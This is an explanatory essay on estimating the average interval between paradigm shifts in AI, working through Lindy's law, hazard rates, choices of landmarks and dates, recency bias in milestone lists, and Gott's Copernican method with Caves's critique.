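# Estimating the average interval between paradigm shifts in AI and weighting recent events

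## The question and the ideas needed to answer it

Forecasters use "paradigm shift" in artificial intelligence loosely, to mean a technical advance large enough to change how developers build or train most leading AI systems. Thomas Kuhn, the historian of science who made the phrase famous, used it more strictly, to mean the replacement of the whole framework within which a science poses its problems. The average interval between paradigm shifts is the average number of years between advances in the forecasters' sense. Forecasters care about this interval because many of them think at least one more such advance is needed for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at nearly all mental work. If they are right, the time until AGI depends largely on when that advance arrives, and the dates of earlier advances are among the few pieces of evidence for estimating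 that.

A neural network is a program made of many simple connected units, and training changes the strength of the connections until the network gives the right outputs. Deep learning means training networks with many layers, usually on a great deal of data. A transformer is a network design from 2017 that processes each word of a text by using information directly from other words in the passage, which makes it practical to train on enormous amounts of text. Large language models (LLMs), the systems behind ChatGPT and its rivals, are mostly big transformers first trained to predict the next word. In training on human feedback, a later stage, people compare a model's answers and the model is trained further to produce answers like the ones they prefer. This stage turned text predictors into chatbots. With test-time reasoning, a model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, and so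 uses more computation on hard questions.

### The dispute over the next breakthrough

Yann LeCun, one of the founders of deep learning, told an audience in Paris in September 2026 that LLMs are not a viable path to human-like intelligence (Alliancy, *Pour Yann Le Cun, “les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence humaine”*, 2026). He wants to build "world models" instead, systems that form an internal picture of their surroundings and predict how these will change. His argument rests on the gap between language and the physical world. In Seoul the following month, he said that any teenager can learn to drive in a few hours of practice, yet nobody has built a car that drives itself under all conditions (凤凰网, *“AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界*, 2026). Gary Marcus, another prominent critic, argued in an on-stage interview at a software conference that pure LLMs will not reach AGI, and that developers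 will need to combine neural networks with symbolic techniques, meaning explicit rules and logic (Antithesis, *Gary Marcus in conversation with Will Wilson*, 2026).

AGI could need a new paradigm and still not be far off, though people often argue from views like these that it is too far off to worry about. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, holds a similar view about the need for a new paradigm and still expects AGI fairly soon. At Davos in January 2026, according to Fortune (2026), he said that AGI may need "one or two more breakthroughs", listed learning from a few examples and better long-term memory among the gaps, and gave a 50% chance of AGI within the decade.

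In *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (May 2026), Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, challenged the same step from premise to conclusion. He and Marcus had already argued over the premise. Marcus had asked *Does AI really need a paradigm shift?* and answered "Probably so". Alexander now grants the premise for the sake of argument and asks how big the missing advance has to be.

Alexander pictures AI methods as a family tree, in which today's chatbots share a recent ancestor with one another and a more distant one with the other descendants of early neural networks. He asks how far back researchers must go to find the branch that leads to AGI. He thinks they need not go back past neural networks, since the brain is one, and probably not past deep learning. He reads LeCun as saying that the field took a wrong turn at LLMs, while Marcus wants to combine deep learning with something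 from outside it. The missing advance would then be about as big as the transformer, or perhaps as big as deep learning.

Many of Alexander's readers objected to the inference from brains to software. Artificial networks copy real neurons only loosely, and nobody knows in detail how the brain learns. If that difference matters, the missing advance could be much larger than Alexander allows, and his answer is very sensitive to its size. One reader, who thought the missing advance was bigger than digital computing, used the same method and got about 80 years.

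Alexander estimates the wait for an advance of a given size using Lindy's law, a rule of thumb under which the median remaining wait equals the time already elapsed. The transformer was nine years old when he wrote, so the median wait for something equally important is nine more years. Deep learning, which he dates to 2010, was sixteen years old, so the median wait for an advance of that size is sixteen more. He also calculates a one-in-four chance of an advance as important as the transformer within three years, and of one as important as deep learning within five. He remarks that people who expect LLMs to be enough for AGI think it will take about the same three to five years.

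That last comparison is a little unfair, since it sets a date with a one-in-four chance beside what is presumably other people's median estimate. By Alexander's own figures, the shift has a 75% chance of taking longer than three to five years, and the median dates are 2035 and 2042. Still, he was arguing against the claim that AGI is too remote to matter, and a one-in-four chance that its missing ingredient is found by about 2030 is enough to counter that claim.

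Alexander also responds to two reasons for expecting a longer wait. The first is that easy discoveries may run out, but fields usually add researchers as they mature, and he thinks the two effects roughly cancel. The number of AI researchers has grown so fast that he regards Lindy's law as an upper bound on the wait. The second is the delay between an invention and its full use. Five years separated the transformer from ChatGPT, but he attributes most of that gap to building up computing power that the leading laboratories now have.

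He also argues, without relying on intervals, that laboratories have untried proposals but little reason to risk money on them while bigger LLMs keep improving. If LLMs stall, he expects a few months of confusion before one of the proposals works. On this view, the date of the next shift depends much more on when LLMs stop improving than on the dates of past breakthroughs. This is the most speculative part of the essay because it assumes that a workable idea already exists.

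The readers objected mainly to Lindy's law itself. For each size of advance, Alexander uses only the time since the last one and ignores every earlier gap on his own list of landmarks, including one of 43 years between 1967 and 2010. One reader applied the rule to past dates and found that it would have predicted a 40-year wait in 2007, three years before modern deep learning, and a one-year wait in 2011, six years before the transformer.

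Lindy's law is expected to be right only about half the time, too early in some cases and too late in others, so two bad forecasts do not refute it. The stronger part of the objection is that the law is meant for people who know only how long ago something last happened, and anyone who can list the dates of past paradigm shifts knows more than that.

### Intervals, rates and hazards

Using the rest of the list requires a few ideas from the statistics of repeated events, which buses and light bulbs illustrate better than AI does.

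An **interval** is the time between two successive events. If buses leave at 9:00, 9:10 and 9:40, the intervals are 10 and 30 minutes. The **open interval** is the time since the latest event. If no other bus has left by 10:20, the open interval is 40 minutes, so the full interval will be at least that long. Averaging only the completed intervals ignores this evidence.

The **rate** is the expected number of events per unit of time. A boiler that breaks down four times in twenty years has a rate of roughly 0.2 breakdowns a year. If the rate stays constant, the mean interval between events is one divided by the rate, which is five years for the boiler.

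The mean and median can differ widely. If five waits for a bus last 2, 3, 4, 5 and 36 minutes, the mean is 10 minutes and the median, the middle value, is 4. Most passengers would call 4 minutes the typical wait, but someone planning a year of commuting needs the mean, because it accounts for the occasional long wait. "The next breakthrough should take about ten years" is therefore ambiguous, because ten years could be the mean or the median. Even if breakthroughs occur at random at a constant rate, with a mean interval of ten years, half of all intervals end within about seven years.

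Lindy's law in its usual form gives a median but no finite mean, because it assigns too much probability to extremely long waits. In an earlier essay, *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (2026), Alexander first says that a process will "on average" continue for as long as it already has, but later correctly calls that figure the median.

The **hazard** is the chance per unit of time that the event happens, given that it has not happened yet. If 20 of 100 working light bulbs fail during a year, the hazard is 20% a year. If it stays at 20%, 16 more fail in the second year and about 13 in the third. The number of failures drops only because fewer bulbs remain, and each working bulb still runs the same risk. For a forecaster in 2026, the next breakthrough is like a bulb that has not failed yet, so the hazard is the quantity to estimate.

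A **regime** is a period in which the conditions that set the rate stay roughly the same. For example, a crossroads might have two crashes a year for eighteen years, then only one crash in the two years after the town installs traffic lights. The average over all twenty years is 1.85 crashes a year, which is close to the old rate and therefore a poor guide to the new one. But two years is a short period, and having only one crash in that time could be luck. AI has the same problem. Funding, the number of researchers and computing power are all far greater than they were in 1967, so the old gaps may be a poor guide to the present, but excluding them leaves hardly any data. Alexander appealed to a change of regime when he answered the objection about earlier gaps by saying that he would give recent breakthroughs more weight.

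### What a long wait can mean

If years go by without a new paradigm, should a forecaster think a shift in the coming year is less likely than before, equally likely or more likely? Each answer is correct for some kinds of event.

Alexander illustrates the first with geysers. A walker who knows nothing about geysers passes one with a sign saying it last erupted 100,000 years ago, then another whose sign says ten minutes ago. Lindy's law puts the chance of an eruption within the next hour at about one in 900 million for the first geyser and six in seven for the second. The walker doesn't know either geyser's rate, and a long silence is evidence that the rate is low, so each further year of quiet lowers the estimated hazard, even if nothing inside the geyser has changed. Similarly, a video-game player hunting for a rare item with an unknown drop rate has reason to think the item rarer after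 each failed attempt.

A Geiger counter beside a radioactive source of known strength clicks once a minute on average. Even after five silent minutes, the expected wait for the next click is still one minute. This is a Poisson process, in which events arrive independently at a constant rate, so the time already waited carries no information about the time remaining. The expected wait stays the same only because the source's strength is known. Beside a rock of unknown radioactivity, silence would again suggest a weak source, and the reasoning about the geyser would apply.

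The hazard can also rise with the wait. A bus that runs every 20 minutes is nearly due after 17. Similarly, someone drawing cards from a shuffled deck in search of a spade has a 13 in 52 chance, or 25%, on the first draw. After ten draws without a spade, the chance is 13 in 42, or 31%, because ten of the other cards are gone.

The same elapsed time can lead to all three forecasts. Suppose three people arrive at a bus stop and learn that the last bus left 17 minutes ago. The first has a timetable with a bus every 20 minutes and expects one in three minutes. The second knows that buses here pass at random, 20 minutes apart on average, and so expects to wait another 20 minutes on average, with even odds of a bus within 14. The third knows nothing about the local buses, applies Lindy's law and gives even odds of waiting another 17 minutes or more. Their forecasts differ because they make different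 assumptions about the process that produces buses, and they cannot tell from the 17 minutes alone who is right.

A story of each kind is plausible for AI. First, nobody may know how rare large breakthroughs are, so a long lull is a sign that they are very rare. On that assumption, if nothing as big as the transformer has appeared by 2033, sixteen years after it, the median date for the next such breakthrough moves to 2049. Second, many groups may be trying many ideas more or less independently, so the chance of success in a given year doesn't depend on the length of the last lull. Third, ideas and computing power may accumulate until somebody can use them, so a long quiet period makes a breakthrough more likely. This third story has some initial appeal because multi-layer networks existed in the 1960s, decades before anyone had the data and the machines to train really large ones.

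Alexander recommends Lindy's law only for "conditions of true ignorance". When forecasters understand a process, he thinks they should model it, as they model an epidemic from how fast the infection spreads and how many people can still catch it. AI research falls between these cases. We have a handful of dates and some knowledge of what drove the advances, which is more than the walker knows about the geyser but much less than a passenger knows from a bus timetable.

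### The steps of an estimate

Estimating the interval therefore takes a series of decisions, and the early ones constrain the later ones.

1. Decide which advances count as paradigm shifts and give each a date.
2. Compute the wait from the latest advance alone, as Alexander does, and then from all of them, with the open interval included.
3. Test whether the rate has really changed or whether a run of short gaps could be luck.
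4. If the recent past looks like a new regime, choose how much extra weight to give it.
5. Ask whether progress builds up between shifts, so that a long wait raises the hazard.
6. Choose the clock. Calendar years are the obvious unit, but breakthroughs may keep better time with computing power or research effort.
7. Turn the result into probabilities for particular dates, and check how well the same method would have done in the past.

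## Deciding which advances count and dating them

Alexander bases his forecast on six advances, which he lists in *New Paradigms Won't Save You*: neural networks in the 1950s, the multi-layer perceptron in 1967, modern deep learning in 2010, the transformer in 2017, training on human feedback in 2022 and test-time reasoning in 2024. A perceptron is a simple neural network that learns its connection strengths from examples, and a multi-layer perceptron stacks several layers of these units. Calculating the intervals requires a definite year for the first entry, and 1957, when Frank Rosenblatt introduced the perceptron at Cornell, is a reasonable choice. This gives a **working list** of 1957, 1967, 2010, 2017, 2022 and 2024, with gaps of 10, 43, 7, 5 and 2 years.

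Alexander presents these advances as landmarks "on the road to modern LLMs", so the list leaves out advances that didn't lead to them. In 1970 most AI researchers wrote programs that searched through possible moves or followed hand-written rules, and the perceptron had not changed that. If a paradigm shift must alter how developers build most leading systems, the two earliest entries qualify only because methods descended from them became dominant decades later. The list also omits the biggest change of that period, the move to programs that apply rules taken from human experts.

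Leaving out a branch of research because it didn't lead to LLMs requires hindsight, though someone forecasting the next step towards AGI may accept that. Nobody in 1975 could have known which branch to leave out, just as we don't know in 2026 which current work later advances will build on.

### Corrections from Alexander's readers

Several of Alexander's readers said that backpropagation was missing from the 43-year gap. Multi-layer networks learn by this method, which works backwards from an error in the output to calculate how much each connection contributed to it and how to adjust each one. Seppo Linnainmaa described the underlying technique in 1970 and Paul Werbos did so independently in 1981, but it became widely known only when David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams published it in *Nature* in 1986. One reader chose 1986 because people stopped unknowingly reinventing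 the method after that.

Another reader asked what had happened in 2010. The usual landmark for deep learning is AlexNet, a large network trained on graphics chips that won the ImageNet image-recognition contest in 2012. In *Critique of Paper by "Deep Learning Conspiracy" (Nature 521 p 436)*, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber points out that networks trained on graphics chips had already won a traffic-sign recognition contest in 2011, with half the error rate of human contestants, and says that AlexNet was very similar to them. He has a stake in the argument, since the 2011 system came from his own laboratory. Still, deep learning has no single obvious start date, and 2010 is only slightly early.

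The average of the completed gaps depends only on the first date, the last date and the number of entries, so for the working list it is (2024 − 1957) ÷ 5, or 13.4 years. Moving deep learning from 2010 to 2012 doesn't change this average, but it shortens Alexander's Lindy estimate for an advance as big as deep learning from sixteen years to fourteen. Adding 1986 lowers the average to 11.2 years and splits the 43-year gap into gaps of 19 and 24 years. The gaps then shrink much less abruptly, which matters for any test of whether the pace has changed.

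There is a strong case for including backpropagation, probably stronger than for the multi-layer perceptron, which was of little use without a good way to train it. Keeping Alexander's six entries as the working list makes estimates easy to compare with his, and they can be checked by repeating them with backpropagation (1986) added.

### How large an advance has to be

Vasant Dhar, in *The Paradigm Shifts in Artificial Intelligence*, divides the same history into far fewer pieces. He follows Kuhn, and each of his four paradigms got past an obstacle that had stopped the one before:

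- Expert systems, from the mid-1960s to the late 1980s, applied rules that engineers extracted from human specialists. Extracting the rules could take years, and large sets of them interacted in unexpected ways.
- Machine learning, from the late 1980s, let programs find the rules in data. People still had to decide which features of the data to feed in, for example by describing a medical scan as showing "inflammation".
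- Deep learning took in raw images, sound and text, and learned the useful features for itself. Each system still did one job.
- "General intelligence" is Dhar's name for the present paradigm, in which developers train a model once on very broad data and people then use it for many tasks.

Dhar gives no starting years for the last two paradigms, deep learning and general intelligence. If they began with AlexNet in 2012 and ChatGPT in 2022, the gaps between paradigms are roughly 23, 24 and 10 years. Dhar treats the transformer and training on human feedback as parts of a paradigm, not as separate shifts. A stricter Kuhnian might shorten the list further, because Dhar identifies a paradigm by its exemplar, the model solution that researchers imitate, and says the last two paradigms share one, the deep neural network.

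A lower threshold has the opposite effect. Alexander's readers also proposed convolutional networks, which suit images and which Yann LeCun used to read handwritten digits in 1989; recurrent networks, which process text one word at a time; and ResNet, a 2015 design that made very deep networks easier to train. Adding these three and backpropagation brings the list to ten entries, with recurrent networks dated to 1997, when the most successful kind appeared. Another reader wanted to remove the transformer, which they saw as only a clever improvement on recurrent networks.

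| List | Years | Completed gaps | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working list | 1957, 1967, 2010, 2017, 2022, 2024 | 10, 43, 7, 5, 2 | 13.4 |
| Working list plus backpropagation | 1957, 1967, 1986, 2010, 2017, 2022, 2024 | 10, 19, 24, 7, 5, 2 | 11.2 |
| With smaller landmarks too | 1957, 1967, 1986, 1989, 1997, 2010, 2015, 2017, 2022, 2024 | 10, 19, 3, 8, 13, 5, 2, 5, 2 | 7.4 |
| Working list without 2022 and 2024 | 1957, 1967, 2010, 2017 | 10, 43, 7 | 20 |
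| Dhar's paradigms, dates approximate | 1965, 1988, 2012, 2022 | 23, 24, 10 | 19 |

The averages range from about 7 to 20 years, even though every list covers the same field over much the same period. They leave out the open interval since the most recent shift, so none of them is yet an estimate of the wait between shifts.

The right threshold depends on what the forecaster thinks is missing. Alexander counts back to the transformer, not to 2024, so he in effect treats human feedback and test-time reasoning as too small to matter for this purpose, even though both are on his list. A forecaster who agrees with him should also drop 2022 and 2024 from the record of past gaps, which raises the average to 20 years. The full working list measures how often advances at least as big as its smallest entry occur. Anyone who uses it to date AGI is assuming that an advance of that size would be enough.

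### Which date to use

An advance can have several dates. Researchers were using attention, which lets a network draw on whichever other words are relevant, for machine translation in 2014. The transformer, which dropped recurrence and relied on attention throughout, appeared in 2017. ChatGPT, which Alexander calls the first commercially successful transformer-based project, came out in 2022. A historian could date the advance by the first idea, the first full demonstration or wide use, with answers up to eight years apart.

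The working list mixes these conventions. It dates the transformer by its research paper, but dates chatbots trained on human feedback by their public release in 2022. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind had published a method for training on human preferences five years earlier, in June 2017, the same month as the transformer paper. Likewise, researchers showed in 2022 that language models do better when prompted to reason step by step, two years before developers released models trained to do so at length.

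Dating the last three entries by when the idea first appeared changes 2017, 2022 and 2024 to 2014, 2017 and 2022. The average completed gap only falls from 13.4 to 13 years, but the latest shift is now four years old instead of two, which doubles a forecast made with Lindy's law. Dating by commercial success would merge two entries, because the transformer and human feedback would both date from ChatGPT.

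The date an idea first appeared is a poor choice for forecasting. Researchers publish thousands of ideas, and only later success shows which ones mattered. The idea behind the next paradigm may already be in print, so by this convention the current open interval could have ended without anyone noticing. Wide use is easy to see at the time but comes late, and forecasters should account for the delay before it separately. The first convincing demonstration is a sensible compromise. Whichever convention a forecaster picks, the forecast will be for that kind of date. A forecaster who dates past shifts by research papers is predicting the next paper, and products may follow years later.

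### One event or many small ones

Some researchers doubt that AI advances come as separate events. In online debates about AI timelines, they argue that even reasoning models, perhaps the largest breakthrough of their time, arrived gradually. OpenAI had a prototype by November 2023, many months before it released o1, its first public reasoning model. The transformer also had forerunners, and it combined several ideas that its inventors could have published separately. Participants in an informal race to train a small language model have cut the training time fifteenfold with 21 innovations, which together changed almost every part of the system.

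Older evidence supports the same conclusion. In 2013 Katja Grace compared decades of progress in chess, Go, physics simulation and two kinds of mathematical problem-solving. According to *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020), she found that improvements tended to be incremental and formed fairly smooth curves when viewed over years.

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence that progress is not entirely gradual. If it were, the dates on any list would be arbitrary, and the intervals between them would mean little. The paper examines which changes reduced the computation needed to train language models, and measures each change by its compute-equivalent gain. If the old method needs computation C to reach some level of performance, and the new method needs C/f(C) to reach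 the same level, the gain is f(C). A gain of 10 means that the new method needs a tenth of the computation.

They began with a small transformer and altered one component at a time, such as the way it encodes word order or the procedure that adjusts its connections. Most changes made less than a twofold difference. All the tested improvements together, including the switch to the transformer, gave a 7.9-fold gain over an LSTM, the type of recurrent network that was standard before 2017. Multiplying the separate gains would have predicted a 21.7-fold gain, so the improvements partly overlap.

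Then Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs and transformers of different sizes and found that the transformer's advantage grew with scale. At an easy performance target the LSTM needed about eight times as much computation, and at a harder one 29 times. When they extrapolated to the training budgets of 2023, they obtained these gains:

| Change | Gain at 2023 scale |
|---|---|
| LSTM to early transformer | 352 |
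| Rebalancing model size and training data | 3.7 |
| Changes whose benefit does not depend on scale | about 2.6 |
| All of these together | 3,360 |

The rebalancing refers to a 2022 finding, known as Chinchilla after the model, that developers should increase training data in proportion to model size. Because gains multiply, the researchers compare them on a logarithmic scale. On that scale, the transformer accounts for 72% of the total gain, and the transformer and the rebalancing together account for 88%. The researchers conclude that progress looks "more punctuated" than smooth exponential trends suggest, with long periods of refinement between rare changes of architecture.

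That conclusion depends on a very long extrapolation. The largest models in these experiments had 29 million parameters (adjustable connection strengths), thousands of times fewer than leading models had in 2023. Few people have studied how LSTMs behave as they grow, and Gundlach and colleagues accept that better tuning could narrow the gap. Their total is also lower than an earlier estimate of 22,000 for 2012 to 2023, and many small innovations could explain part of the difference. I therefore trust the ranking more than the exact shares, especially because the two big changes still made up most of the total when the researchers varied the difference in scaling by 25% in either direction.

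This is good support for counting the transformer as one large event, but it doesn't settle which other advances to count. Training on human feedback makes a model more useful without reducing the computation needed to train it, so it has almost no effect on this measure. Reasoning is also outside the study, though Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that it was equivalent to about a tenfold increase in training computation, with a model that costs much more to run. Ranking advances purely by training efficiency would put the Chinchilla rebalancing on the list before human feedback, which seems wrong given how much human feedback improved chatbots.

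Both sides can be partly right because gains grow with scale. Developers adopted the transformer within a few years, but its benefits increased as they steadily spent more on computation. A sudden invention can therefore produce a smooth curve of performance. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests that researchers may have found algorithms that work best at large scale because they were scaling up and needed such algorithms. In that case, the transformer looks like a larger advance partly because of the spending that followed it.

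### Jumps in measured performance

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, tried to replace historians' judgement with measurement. Its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially revised in 2020) counts sudden jumps in technological records and measures them in years of progress at the earlier rate. Suppose a record stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by two units a year. A new machine that reaches 800 has added 200 units, or a hundred years of progress, in five years, so it is 95 years ahead of schedule. The group counted jumps of at least ten years and called those of at least a hundred years large.

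Across 38 trends, the study found 88 jumps above the lower threshold, 39 of them large. The 88 jumps came from 63 events, because one event can cause jumps in several trends. Only ten events produced a large jump that also stood out clearly from the earlier trend. The best known of these is the development of nuclear weapons, which increased explosive energy for a given weight by as much as about seven thousand years of progress at the earlier rate would have.

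These counts are weak evidence of how often technologies jump in general, because the researchers looked for trends that seemed likely to contain jumps. AI Impacts describes the result as a loose upper bound on the frequency in similar trends. Even in this selected group, 18 of the 38 trends had no jump of ten years or more.

AlexNet fails this test because it was less than ten years ahead of the trend in image recognition, and the ratings of the best chess programs show no ten-year jump between 1984 and 2018. A list of AI paradigm shifts built this way might therefore omit deep learning. However, the image-recognition trend was based on only two earlier years of contest results, which is a weak baseline. The test can also miss major advances. AI Impacts found no ten-year jump in the reduction of American syphilis deaths when penicillin arrived.

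Measuring progress still requires judgement about what trend to expect. The tonnage of British warships shows eleven jumps if the expected trend is linear or exponential, and none if it is hyperbolic, meaning that the growth rate itself keeps rising. Some advances also appear more as a change in the rate of progress than as a jump. The number of books produced in western Europe had been doubling every 104 years, but began doubling every 43 years shortly after the printing press was invented. The transformer may be another example, since participants in the online debates see at most a change in the slope of language models' error rates around the time it appeared.

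AI Impacts wanted to know how often performance surprises people. For that purpose, its test is better than a historian's list because the rules are explicit and anyone can check the numbers. A forecaster who thinks AGI needs a new kind of system is instead asking how often methods change, and a new method can be decisive even if results don't jump in its first year.

### Why recent events crowd the list

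Three of the six entries on the working list date from the last ten years. AI progress may have sped up, but people also remember recent events in more detail and find it hard to tell which of them will still seem important in fifty years.

The same pattern appears in much longer histories. In his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*, the inventor Ray Kurzweil charted major events from the early universe to the present and argued that the shrinking gaps pointed to a coming "singularity", when technological change becomes explosively fast. The data came from the forecaster Theodore Modis, who had compiled 28 milestones from thirteen sources (Modis, *Links between Entropy, Complexity, and the Technological Singularity*, 2024). *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution* (2024) reproduces the series, which starts with the Milky Way 10 billion years ago, then life on Earth at 4 billion, complex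 cells at 2 billion, multicellular life at 1 billion, the Cambrian explosion at 430 million and mammals at 210 million, and continues to the Internet. Each of these early entries is about half as old as the one before, or a little less.

The last four entries on the working list follow nearly the same rule. In 2026 they are 16, 9, 4 and 2 years old.

Schmidhuber (2006) noted that the intervals between the most notable events in 40,000 years of human history seem to be shrinking towards zero within a few decades, and asked whether this impression might just come from the way people allocate memory to the past. For example, a field might make one equally important advance every year. A historian who devotes as much space to the last few years as to the previous decade, and as much again to the decades before that, might pick advances that are 32, 16, 8, 4 and 2 years old. The gaps between them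 would be 16, 8, 4 and 2 years, so the field would seem to be accelerating fast even though its pace was constant.

Treating all the entries as equal makes the problem worse. Modis defined a milestone's importance as the complexity it added multiplied by the time until the next milestone. He assumed that all his milestones were about equally important, so the complexity each one added is inversely proportional to the gap after it. If the gaps shrink because of how people choose events, the calculated complexity per milestone rises for the same reason. A forecaster listing AI advances makes the same assumption by counting human feedback and the invention of neural networks as one event each.

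In *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, Modis tested his series against later events. The exponential trend implied new milestones in 2008, 2015 and 2018, but he saw none. This would be expected if the crowding of milestones near the present came from memory, because the crowding would then not continue into the future. It also fits Modis's own explanation, that change had begun to slow. The result is weak evidence for either explanation because Modis himself judged whether a milestone had occurred, and someone else could have put deep learning close to 2015.

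Modis later added AI to the series. For *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), he assembled 128 milestones, including 25 from ChatGPT that he checked and edited, and classed as major any event that appeared at least twice. He treats AI as the latest of 14 major milestones, comparable in importance to the Internet, and expects the next around 2050 to 2052. Requiring two mentions is a sensible guard against one person's enthusiasms. It protects less against hindsight, because contributors who live at the same time tend to share similar views of recent events, and ChatGPT learned from what people of that time wrote.

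The choice of subject can also introduce bias. Hernandez and Brown note that Grace regarded her own estimates as optimistic, partly because problems with fast progress attract more attention. People write histories of AI because AI is moving fast, and few would have counted its paradigm shifts in 1990.

The recent acceleration may still be real, since real acceleration would also produce a crowded list. One check is to imagine a list drawn up in 2060, which might well combine the transformer, human feedback and test-time reasoning into a single entry, "large language models". If that entry is dated 2017, the list's four dates are 1957, 1967, 2010 and 2017, and the average gap is again 20 years.

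### Why the working list stops at 2024

No advance of 2025 or 2026 seems to have gained wide recognition as a new paradigm. Alexander, writing in May 2026, lists nothing after test-time reasoning. The strongest candidate is probably the AI agent, an LLM that uses software tools and works through long tasks with little supervision. Agents have changed what people do with AI, but developers build them mainly from transformers, with more of the training that produced reasoning models. It is therefore hard to count agents as a separate shift without also counting many earlier improvements of similar size. The world models that LeCun favours would be a clearer break, but so far they have not displaced LLMs as the basis of the leading general-purpose systems.

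An important advance could still have gone unrecognised. The transformer's advantage was modest in small models and grew with scale, so Gundlach and colleagues warn that researchers may not recognise a transformative method until somebody spends heavily on it. Some methods might do worse than existing ones in small trials and better in large ones. Forecasters can therefore say only that no shift has been recognised in the two years since 2024. If a paper from 2025 turns out to have started the next paradigm, the interval they now treat as ongoing will have ended in 2025.

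## Estimating from the last advance alone and from all of them

The simplest estimate of the wait for the next paradigm shift uses only the time since the last one. Alexander forecasts this way in *New Paradigms Won't Save You*. If a years have passed since the last advance of a given size, then under Lindy's law, the chance of another within the next t years is t/(t + a). This formula follows from one assumption about when the forecaster asks.

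### A random moment in the interval

In 1969 J. Richard Gott, later an astrophysicist at Princeton, visited the Berlin Wall, which was then eight years old. He was touring Europe and saw the Wall only because it happened to be there, so he assumed that his visit fell at a random point in its life, with a 50% chance of being in the middle half. At the start of the middle half, a quarter of the Wall's life is over, so its future is three times as long as its past, or 24 years. At the end, its future is a third as long as its past, or two years and eight months. Gott told a friend that the Wall's remaining life had a 50% chance of falling between those two figures, and the Wall came down 20 years later.

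Gott published the method in *Nature* as *Implications of the Copernican principle for our future prospects* (1993). The Copernican principle is the assumption, common in astronomy, that we do not occupy a special place in the universe, and Gott extended it to time. His main example was the human species, whose total lifespan he estimated at 0.2 million to 8 million years with 95% confidence.

The same reasoning gives Lindy's law for paradigm shifts. Let T be the full length of the current interval, from the last shift to the next, and let a be the part that has already passed. If the forecaster arrives at a random moment in the interval, the fraction a/T is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. The next shift comes within t years if T is at most a + t, which means that a/T is at least a/(a + t). The probability of this is 1 − a/(a + t), or t/(a + t).

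The chance is one quarter when t is a third of a, one half when t equals a, and three quarters when t is three times a. With nine years since the transformer and sixteen since deep learning, this reproduces Alexander's medians of nine and sixteen years and his one-in-four chances within three and about five years. It also gives three-in-four chances within 27 and 48 years. At Gott's usual 95% confidence, the next advance as important as the transformer will come between 12 weeks and 351 years from now, which is too wide a range to be of much use.

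### Why the average wait is infinite

Under Lindy's law, if the last advance was a years ago, the chance of waiting more than t further years for the next is a/(a + t). Nine years after the transformer, that gives a 1% chance that nothing as important appears for another 891 years. These rare long waits greatly raise the mean. If no further wait could exceed 100 years, the mean would be about 22 years. With a limit of 1,000 years it would be 42, and with 10,000 it would be 63. Every tenfold increase in the limit adds about 21 years, so without a limit the mean is infinite.

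The mathematician Benoît Mandelbrot, who gave Lindy's law its name, nevertheless stated it in terms of the mean, saying that a career will on average continue for as long as it has already lasted. Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher, points out in *The Lindy Effect* (2023) that the mean and the median cannot both equal the time elapsed, a. If the mean does, the chance of still waiting after a further time t must be (a/(a + t))², which falls much faster than if the median does. For the transformer, the median wait would then be 3.7 years instead of nine, with a one-in-four chance of an advance within 17 months.

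Ord also warns against relying on the extreme end of the distribution, because nobody has observed the waits of thousands of years that the mean can depend on. The median and even the 90th percentile are much less sensitive to such waits.

### Forecasters who arrive at special moments

Gott (2007), in *Longevity of the Human Spaceflight Program*, says he would not use his formula at a wedding to predict how long the marriage will last. The guests are there because the marriage is beginning, so they have not arrived at a random moment. Similarly, many people start asking about the next AI paradigm because they have just heard about the last one.

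Lindy's law gives absurd answers just after a shift. A month after the transformer paper appeared in June 2017, the rule would have given even odds of an equally important advance within another month, and a 92% chance of one within a year. The predicted wait grows by a year for every year that passes, then drops back to zero at the next shift. But a breakthrough is no reason to expect another one the following week, unless it opens the way to others very quickly.

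Alexander avoids the worst of this by counting from the transformer and deep learning. For the latest entry on the working list, test-time reasoning in 2024, the rule gives even odds of another shift by 2028 and a 71% chance within five years. That forecast is based only on two years without a shift. In *A time-invariant version of Laplace’s rule* (2022), Jaime Sevilla and Ege Erdil of the research organisation Epoch AI warn against this use of a closely related formula, which they consider unsuitable when the period observed is much shorter than the period forecast.

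The timing can also be biased the other way. Some people ask about the next paradigm because the current one seems to be nearing its end. If they are right, they are asking late in the interval, and the rule overestimates the remaining wait. The two biases don't necessarily cancel.

### What the random moment can and cannot prove

Carlton Caves, a physicist at the University of New Mexico, argues in *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age* (2000) that even a truly random arrival does not justify Gott's predictions. Someone who finds a process under way, with no idea when it started, can reasonably think they are equally likely to be at any point in it. But once they learn its age, they should take their earlier beliefs about how long such processes last, rule out the lengths shorter than that age, and scale up the probabilities of the rest.

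Suppose a timer runs for exactly 30 minutes and has been ticking for 20. Gott's rule gives a two-in-three chance that at least ten minutes remain. Anyone who also knows the timer's total length knows that exactly ten remain, even if they walked into the room at a random moment.

Caves shows that Gott's rule is correct only if the prior probability density for a total length T is proportional to 1/T². This prior has no built-in timescale, so a process that has lasted ten years has the same chance of lasting another ten years as a process that has lasted ten days has of lasting another ten days. The rule is therefore reasonable for a process with no identifiable timescale, but Caves thinks that most human activities have one. A theatre production, for example, has to survive its first reviews, then the departure of its stars, and then changes of taste over decades.

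Caves also offered Gott a bet. In December 1999 he listed 24 dogs owned by people in his department and picked the six that were more than ten years old. Gott's rule gave each an even chance of living to twice its age. Caves offered to stake $1,000 per dog that it would not, at odds of two to one in Gott's favour, but Gott declined. In a second paper under the same title, *Predicting future duration from present age* (2008), Caves reported that all six dogs had died and that he would have won every bet.

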